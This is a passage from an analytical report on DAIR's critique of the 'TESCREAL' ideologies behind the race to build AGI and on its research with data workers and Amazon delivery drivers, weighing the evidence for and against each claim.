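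These episodes show that some influential people held such attitudes. Gebru and Torres go further and call the attitudes "pervasive", which is a claim about thousands of people. Torres described an earlier article on the subject as a catalogue of the more shocking cases, and such a catalogue can't show how common the attitudes are.

The evidence about money is stronger because the sums and dates are easy to check. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to the Singularity Institute, which the Rationalist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to work on advanced AI. Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, were early backers of DeepMind. Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of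 its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed in fraud.

So people with these beliefs funded AGI companies when, as Gebru remembers it, much of the field was laughing at the idea. It is less clear whether the beliefs still drive the race to build AGI. Microsoft's reported investment in OpenAI reached $10 billion in 2023, far more than any of these early sums. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google seek profit but calls the ideology "no less integral". The companies may have been founded because of ideology and grown so large because of profit. A good test would be to compare laboratories whose founders and funders had these ties with laboratories where neither did.

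### Paradise, extinction and the problem of testing

Gebru and Torres compare the bundle to a religion because its members expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction. Bostrom has estimated that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. By longtermist arithmetic, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸) would then save 10⁴⁰ future lives on average, compared with about 8 billion people alive today. Someone who accepts this calculation can justify neglecting almost any present problem, or building AGI themselves if they think they would build it more safely than anyone else.

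Brennan replies that hardly anyone who works on AI risk reasons from such tiny probabilities. They generally expect powerful AI within decades, and philosophers in these movements treat the arithmetic as a paradox to solve. Brennan adds that concern for future people is ordinary, since most of the people climate change will hurt have not been born yet.

The last part of the paper's argument is about engineering and does not depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but AGI has no agreed definition, let alone an intended use. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while the AI developer Peter Voss describes it as a computer that matches a well-educated human's cognitive abilities in real time. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design adequate safety tests for a system that is supposed to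 do everything, and they recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

One of the paper's examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as crushed glass. A program that translates Tigrinya, by contrast, has a defined task, so its makers can measure how often it fails. Another example is the translation company Lesan. Investors walked away from it because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large models did badly in the Ethiopian languages it served. Lesan's co-founder is a DAIR fellow, so Gebru was not neutral in that case.

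The argument shows that nobody can certify a general system as safe for every use, but not that testing one is futile. Engineers test an ordinary computer, which also has no single purpose, as part of a particular machine, such as an aircraft. They can also test a general model for particular dangers. The EU AI Act relies on this kind of partial testing when it requires makers of the most capable models to run adversarial tests.

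### Who has taken it up

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a November paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, is the clearest recent example of research that relies on the argument. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, held between 2020 and 2025, by main subject. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

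Silva and Oduro cite Gebru and Torres to explain this result, arguing that the omission is no accident because the field's intellectual roots lie in eugenics. But their count can't support that explanation. They told the models to put each paper in only one class, and defined AI ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally be classed as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions were their main design decision. Part of the gap comes from those definitions, and ordinary specialisation could account for much of the rest.

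Other researchers cite the paper without relying on its argument. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues, including Gebru's former Google colleague Margaret Mitchell, list it among works that question the motives behind AGI. They argue that "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement about goals and that researchers should choose specific ones. Gebru and Torres reach a similar conclusion, but the 2025 paper's reasoning does not depend on the history of eugenics. A citation of this kind shows that Gebru and Torres's paper has entered the academic debate, but not that it has changed anyone's mind.

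The acronym reached the press before the paper did. By the time Torres explained it in Truthdig, the *Financial Times*, Business Insider and VentureBeat had all used or investigated it, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while included "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. DAIR's page on the subject, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also points to an article by Ethan Zuckerman in *Prospect*.

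Interest in the TESCREAL argument picked up again in autumn 2026. In September, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), an essay for Tech Policy Press, used the idea to warn that an "AI cult" threatens democracy. In October, *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It* (Wallens, 2026) applied it to the industry's warnings of catastrophe. A day earlier, the Catholic magazine *Crisis* had published *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), which credits Gebru and Torres and calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism". Sammons objects that a strict longtermist sees no moral difference between a baby on the floor and a possible person a thousand years from now. The article's publication in a Catholic magazine is good evidence that the idea has spread well beyond DAIR's usual audience.

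However, it is easy to overcount the argument's influence by including criticism that only resembles it. Gil Durán's bestseller *The Nerd Reich* concerns "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires", as Durán told Hendrix (2026), in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*. Durán summarizes the book as an account of a plan to end democracy with the help of cryptocurrency and AI, which resembles the TESCREAL argument but doesn't show that Durán took anything from it. The journalism critic Jeff Jarvis likewise writes of "AI cultists" in Jarvis (2026), *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*. The physicist and writer Adam Becker prefers "the ideology of technological salvation", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff uses "The Mindset". These names suggest that several observers have noticed a similar pattern and that many of them can describe it without the acronym.

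Maréchal reports that some colleagues in civil society find the acronym off-putting, and is willing to use other terms. Maréchal thinks the larger obstacle is that most political and media elites avoid the subject, which leads junior policy staff to assume it can't be important. Torres complained in November 2026 that only a handful of journalists knew about the movement.

No law or company policy can yet be traced to the argument, and Torres's own plans suggest that efforts to persuade legislators have barely begun. In *Humor and Dread* (2026), Torres described talks with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute". After the midterm elections, Torres expressed hope in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) that the institute could influence newly elected progressives in Congress. It still had no name or website.

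### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the TESCREAL label groups opponents together. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone and wants research to stop, while Andreessen thinks that delaying AI costs lives. Torres answers that the two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone, and that their visions of the future are otherwise "more or less identical".

Brennan accepts part of this. A medieval peasant who heard about American politics would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free criticism, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for what they share. TESCREAL can likewise help outsiders see assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both take for granted, such as that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But the peasant couldn't use "liberal democracy" to predict how either party votes on taxes,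 and a legislator can't use TESCREAL to predict whether someone wants to speed AI up or ban it, which is what the legislator most needs to know.

A different objection is that an idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Galton also pioneered the statistics of correlation, and nobody rejects correlation because of his eugenics. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to Gebru and Torres. It traces their rhetoric to theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, which may count against their view too if an idea's origins can discredit it.

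Gebru and Torres can reasonably reply that they are mainly asking what drives the race to build AGI. History is relevant to that question, and so is their claim that discriminatory attitudes persist. But the history is not relevant to whether AGI would be dangerous, which depends on how the systems behave.

Many people who work on AI safety also hold few of the seven beliefs. Brennan says it is not uncommon for effective altruists to worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Gebru conceded something similar at the Truthdig event, saying that the "REAL" part of the acronym need not be transhumanist. The paper also accepts that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to the ideologies, but claims that the ideologies still drive the race.

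That reply protects the claim about founders and funders, but it makes the label risky to apply to anyone else. Torres's Truthdig article on the acronym adds to the problem by defining a "TESCREAList" in two ways: as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. An effective altruist who reads LessWrong might meet the second definition but not the first. A survey would help show how many people hold all the ideologies. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, Sirius promised a poll of readers and veterans of transhumanist culture, though volunteers from one magazine's audience would be a poor sample of AI researchers.

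The harshest charge comes from James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh, in their article "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They were still contesting the acronym in 2025 on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times*, where they also discussed alternatives to "bourgeois futurism". Their position shows that a person can want radical technology without sharing the politics of Silicon Valley billionaires.

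"Conspiracy theory" is too strong if it means a theory about a secret plot, because Gebru and Torres rely heavily on manifestos, books and grants that their subjects made public. Brennan makes the complaint more precisely, arguing that every social movement does much of what Torres finds sinister, such as raising funds and advising people on how to talk to journalists.

The argument does share a weakness with conspiracy theories, in that almost any connection can count as evidence. Globaia's guide lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Sammons admits that most people given the label reject it, then says it fits them anyway. If denials never count against the theory, the people who use it need to explain what evidence would count against it.

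### A researcher who wants to stop AGI

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AGI will kill everyone within twenty years, and therefore want governments to ban it. The history of eugenics is relevant to her vocabulary. According to Torres, Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined the term by reference to transhumanism, so her central concept has the origins that Gebru and Torres describe. But to show that she shares eugenic attitudes, a critic would need evidence from her own work, such as a claim that some groups of people are innately less intelligent.

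If Open Philanthropy pays her salary, her dependence on an organisation that also gave money to OpenAI could affect which questions she asks, but it wouldn't show what she believes. DAIR has taken money from large foundations while Gebru criticised technology leaders' power over philanthropy.

She plainly believes in the apocalypse, but whether she believes in the utopia needs separate evidence. A 10% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive today is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and she can favour a ban on that ground alone, without caring about digital people or distant galaxies. One test is whether she would still want the ban if humans could never leave Earth. The evidence is clearer for Yudkowsky, who was asked how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI and answered that enough people must survive to keep "a chance of reaching the stars someday".

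The claim that she drives the race is even harder to support, since she is trying to stop it. A critic would have to show that warnings like hers speed it up. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is a precedent, as it warned of doom and influenced Musk, who helped to found OpenAI the following year. In her case, the evidence might be a company that raised money or recruited staff because of her work.

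She can fully accept the argument about testing, because if nobody can test AGI for safety, that is a reason to ban it. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. So wanting to halt AGI can't be enough to make someone a TESCREAList.

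## The data labor campaign

The TESCREAL argument concerns the people who fund and run AI companies. DAIR has also studied what it calls data workers, who label the images that AI systems learn from, check the systems' output and remove violent videos from social media. It has done more original research on these workers than on hype or TESCREAL, and it has helped a few of them directly. It has had much less effect on laws or company practice.

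### What data workers do

A program usually learns to recognise cats from thousands of pictures in which people have marked the cats. *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 essay by Williams, Miceli and Gebru in the magazine *Noema*, traces the modern form of this work to 2009, when researchers released ImageNet, a huge set of pictures that people had labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform splits large jobs into tiny tasks and distributes them among many workers, who often earn a few cents per task. In 2012 a neural network beat every rival at recognising objects in ImageNet pictures, and demand for labelled data grew rapidly.

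Some data workers supply the data themselves, for example by uploading selfies. Content moderators decide which posts break a platform's rules, and their decisions also train the software that filters later posts. Other workers pretend to be chatbots for start-ups whose product doesn't work yet. The sociologist Antonio Casilli estimates that over 160 million people do some kind of data work, as Democracy Now! reported in August 2026.

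DAIR's first complaint is about pay. Williams and her co-authors found wages as low as $1.46 an hour after tax. They also cite an average of $1.77 per task, which is hard to interpret without knowing how long a task takes. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, a 2025 conference paper by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, adds that workers lose money they have earned because employers don't pay for breaks, overtime or training, clients reject finished work, and platforms hold back earnings until a worker reaches a minimum.

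The second complaint is about contracts. AI companies often hire through outsourcing firms, which recruit refugees, prisoners and others with few alternatives. Workers who speak little English may receive their instructions in English and lose their jobs or accounts if they misunderstand them. Many workers have also signed non-disclosure agreements, so they risk legal trouble if they talk about these conditions.

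The third is about what moderators have to watch, including murders, suicides and the sexual abuse of children. In Kenya, the outsourcing firm Sama used monitoring software to make sure its moderators for Meta judged violence in a video within 50 seconds, however long or disturbing the video was. Williams and colleagues link such work to anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress.

They conclude that people who work on AI ethics should make labour their central concern, ahead of removing bias from data. They argue that if companies couldn't exploit workers, harmful systems would cost more to build and so would spread more slowly. This is plausible, but the essay gives no figures for data work's share of costs. Miceli and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that such tasks take up about 80% of the hours spent on AI development, but at these wages that could still be a small part of the cost.

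The essay proposes that workers organise across borders and pay grades. Its best example is Amazon, where more than 8,700 employees signed an open letter on climate policy in 2019. Two of the organisers say Amazon disciplined and threatened them over the campaign. But Amazon dismissed them only later, hours after a colleague invited office staff to hear warehouse workers describe their conditions. The National Labor Relations Board found the dismissals illegal.

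KQED, a public radio station, invited the authors to discuss the essay on air. Later DAIR projects followed one of the essay's proposals by planning research with workers and according to their needs.

### The Data Workers' Inquiry

Milagros Miceli had studied data workers since 2018, in places including the slums of Buenos Aires. She writes in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that she won awards for this research while the workers' conditions stayed the same. In 2023 she began planning a project in which the workers would be the researchers. Other funders hesitated to pay workers to name and organise against their employers, and Gebru was the first to agree. DAIR runs the project with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, and the German research ministry has also funded it.

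The method goes back to Karl Marx, who in 1880 sent French workers a list of 100 questions about their jobs. Marx believed that only workers could fully describe their conditions, and that answering the questions would prepare them to act together. Miceli's team kept this aim but let the workers write the questions.

The team mostly recruited people it already knew. Candidates had to be data workers involved in organising their colleagues. Those who joined agreed to work 50 to 70 hours over two to three months at €35 an hour, the starting wage of an academic researcher in Germany. That comes to between €1,750 and €2,450 each. They also received training in research methods, an adviser from the team and a budget to pay interviewees and artists.

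Each worker or group then chose a question, interviewed or surveyed colleagues and decided how to present the results. Local lawyers checked every piece before publication. The workers own what they made, and anyone may reuse it with credit. A journalist can therefore draw on a worker's account without asking the worker to relive the experience in another interview.

By May 2025 the project had published 16 pieces by workers in Kenya, Venezuela, Syria, Lebanon, Brazil and Germany. According to the conference paper, the first phase, from 2023 to 2025, involved 25 workers and produced 21 pieces. Wilington Shitawa, a former annotator in Nairobi, made a comic about his colleagues. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who had moderated posts for Meta, wrote a report on how a shortage of moderators let calls for violence spread during the war in Tigray. Yasser Alrayes, an engineering student in Syria, and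 a worker using the pseudonym Ruba linked poor training and conditions to poor-quality data, which should concern AI companies even apart from the workers' welfare.

Three moderators at Telus Digital in Germany made a podcast that named both Telus and Meta, although they had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. They spoke German so that their accents in English wouldn't identify them, and a producer distorted their voices. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data labeler working in Colombia, put her own name on an animated film but left out the names of the platforms that employ her.

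### Botlhokwa Ranta's inquiry

Botlhokwa Ranta grew up in Diepkloof, a township in Johannesburg, and moved to Nairobi in 2021 to moderate content for Meta through Sama. She joined the project with three colleagues, but they disagreed about what to study and stopped working together. Ranta decided to investigate the position of migrant women at Sama. Because they depended on work visas, they were more exposed to abuse and less able to leave.

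Ranta interviewed women she had worked with and collected so much material that she struggled to turn it into a story. Miceli's team helped with the structure and hired a copy editor. Ranta rejected the first sample illustrations and eventually chose a designer from Brazil and an illustrator from Germany. The resulting zine (a small illustrated magazine), "The Unknown Women of Content Moderation" (2024), describes sexual, physical and mental abuse.

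Going back over these stories distressed Ranta, who had lived through some of the same things. The team brought in a trauma therapist for her and the other workers, and Miceli regrets not having done so sooner.

During her interviews, Ranta also learned that a group of former Sama workers, mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi. They had lost their jobs after a legal action against Sama and Meta, and many had unpaid rent and visas that were running out. Ranta, the project team and an allied organisation, Superrr, raised money that paid for passports and plane tickets, and eleven women went home. This is the clearest practical result of any DAIR project. The research led to this help, and it is hard to see who else would have provided it. But the effort did not change how Sama or Meta treat later migrant workers.

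### Hearings, a new association and a treaty

Several of the workers took their findings to the European Parliament. Sakine Mohamadi Bozorg, a moderator in Berlin, testified there in February 2024, according to the biographies in Data Workers' Inquiry's *The Team*. Fuentes Anaya based her testimony on a statement she had written with other Latin American workers. Miceli read out a letter from the German moderators listing the demands from their podcast.

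Miceli and colleagues write that the project's findings have "directly informed policymakers" and that its results show the method can influence legislation. Their only source for the first claim is Miceli's own account of the project. She describes the panel in Parliament but names no law, amendment or official decision that resulted. Most data workers do not get such a hearing, but testimony alone does not show an effect on policy.

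In February 2025 a group of Kenyan workers launched the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for fair pay and mental health care. The founders had the idea and asked the project for support. Miceli's team then helped organise the launch and asked other organisations to back it. Three of the association's leaders, including its head, Joan Kinyua, are also among the project's worker-researchers. DAIR therefore deserves credit for helping the association get started, but not for creating it.

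The case of the German moderators is less clear. Miceli writes that the team stood by them "when they founded a workers' council", an elected body that represents staff to their employer. According to the conference paper, the moderators already had a council when they joined the project. The team may have known and supported them earlier, but the inquiry itself can't have led to the council.

The campaign's most important possible effect on labour standards is at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate them. In 2025 the ILO committed to a treaty on platform work, which people get through an app or website. Before the final vote, *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, by Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues including Kinyua, assessed how well the draft would protect data workers and recommended changes.

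The ILO adopted the treaty, Convention No. 193, on 12 June 2026. It covers pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm and whether companies wrongly treat employees as contractors, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty covers.

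This is close to what DAIR wanted, but there is no public evidence that its report changed the text. Other groups were lobbying too. Privacy International's *The ILO Convention on decent work in the platform economy* describes a joint effort with allies around the world to strengthen workers' rights in the draft. Evidence of DAIR's influence would be a delegate who cited its report, or a passage on data work added to the draft after the report came out. The treaty will bind only the countries that ratify it, and it may do little for people like Ranta, who worked for an outsourcing firm rather than through a platform.

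Neither Miceli nor the conference paper names a company that has changed its pay, contracts or mental health support because of the project. Miceli acknowledges that the project "didn't fix data work or change the AI industry".

### Amazon's drivers

DAIR's other large labour study is about people supervised by AI systems. Adrienne Williams, the first author of the *Noema* essay, used to deliver parcels for Amazon. The essay includes drivers because the data they generate could help train the machines that may replace them. Williams developed the subject in a fellowship on how surveillance hides unpaid work, according to Just Tech's profile *Adrienne Williams*.

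Williams, Hanna and Sandra Barcenas published the study, *Driven Down*, in October 2025. *How Amazon Is Laying Off Some Workers While Spying on Others* (Muldowney and Hanna, 2025), in DAIR's podcast newsletter, explains that the study combined in-depth interviews with Williams's own experience. The study found that apps, scanners, sensors and cameras track drivers all day, push them to work faster and punish them inconsistently. It also accused Amazon of wage theft, partly because drivers must complete unpaid training at home after the software reports a mistake. A slide on DAIR's project page, *Worker surveillance and wage theft*, puts the loss from one safety app, Mentor, at $1,875 to $7,800, a range wide enough to suggest a rough estimate.

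The interviews are most useful where they show how the systems interact. In *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire*, an article for the technology site *Futurism*, Wilkins retells the story of a driver the researchers call Pablo, who braked hard when a lorry came towards him in his lane. The van's camera showed that he had done the right thing, but Mentor still cut his safety score from 850 to about 650, and his manager didn't know how to correct it. Another driver, Johnny, said he lost his job after faulty sensors recorded seven seatbelt violations while he was wearing his belt.

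These are the drivers' own accounts, and checking them would require records from Amazon or its contractors. Wilkins prints no reply from Amazon to the study. Amazon generally says the cameras are there for safety. The drivers respond that the software rewards some dangerous habits, such as braking sharply at a yellow light regardless of what is behind the van.

The study recommended five changes at Amazon. The company would take direct responsibility for drivers, whom it employs through contractors, and cut back surveillance. People would check the routes that software plans and review customers' complaints about drivers, and drivers would have a safe way to report dangerous customers.

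The first of these demands has since gained political support in New York. In August 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a bill by council member Tiffany Cabán to protect delivery workers, according to *Mayor Mamdani Joins Push to Reclassify Amazon Delivery Drivers as Employees* (Dellinger, 2026). But the demand is older than DAIR's study. In 2023 the staff of one Amazon contractor joined the Teamsters union and began a long legal fight to have Amazon recognised as their joint employer, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Trump Settlement Win Showed Just How Tough Delivery Drivers Have It* (2026). The union is a more obvious source for the bill than DAIR.

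### What DAIR added

Much of what DAIR says about data work was known before its projects began. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri had popularised the term "ghost work" for it, and Sarah Roberts published a book about content moderators in 2019. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman had built Turkopticon, a site where Mechanical Turk workers rate the people who hire them. In 2022 *TIME* reported on a lawsuit against Sama and Meta, and in January 2023 it revealed that Kenyan workers had earned about $2 an hour making ChatGPT safer. Workers at Sama were trying to unionise before the Data Workers' Inquiry existed, and Gebrekidan says she lost her job for it.

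DAIR was also not the first to revive Marx's method. A German collective used it in call centres in 1999, and researchers in Scotland later used it with delivery workers. DAIR's contribution was to apply it to AI across ten countries and to pay workers a researcher's wage, with legal and psychological support. Ranta's zine also suggests that a colleague can obtain testimony an outsider would probably miss.

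### How common are these harms?

The obvious objection is that 25 workers can't represent an industry of millions, especially when the researchers chose only people who were already organising. Workers with serious grievances are more likely to organise, and may be more likely to interview colleagues who share them. The researchers also openly side with the workers. Ranta's zine shows that women at Sama suffered abuse, but not how common it was.

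Miceli and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. They preferred organisers because organisers have the knowledge and contacts to cope if an employer retaliates, which is a danger for workers under non-disclosure agreements. They also deny that any choice of method is neutral, and they value research that workers can act on above academic prestige. They didn't exclude dissent. One participant openly supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which made the team wonder whether it had assumed too much about workers' politics.

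The paper also acknowledges the team's own influence. Every edit made a piece clearer but risked replacing the worker's voice with the researchers', and some academics asked what the team had contributed if the workers were the authors. The workers disagreed about what to call themselves. Some Kenyan moderators thought of themselves as tech workers, while German moderators insisted they were data workers. A group of labellers on gig platforms set themselves apart from moderators, who they thought had better legal protection. A single figure for "data workers" could therefore hide large differences between these groups.

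None of this shows how common these abuses are. The reply justifies using the method to find out what can go wrong and to help workers respond, but not to support Miceli's broader statement that wage theft and retaliation "keep the system running". That statement is about how the whole industry works, and supporting it requires wage records or a representative survey.

Research on Amazon shows how interviews and surveys can complement each other. The Shift Project's *Amazon Drives Low Wages*, a large Harvard study from the same month as *Driven Down*, compared drivers at Amazon, UPS and FedEx and found that Amazon's drivers earned $19 an hour on average, against $35 for unionised drivers at UPS. DAIR's interviews could not have established that gap. But survey researchers would be unlikely to discover that one safety system can clear a driver while another punishes him, unless they had already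 heard Pablo's story and knew to ask. Ranta's interviews could likewise help researchers design a survey in Nairobi to find out how many migrant moderators have stayed in an abusive job because they feared losing their visas.
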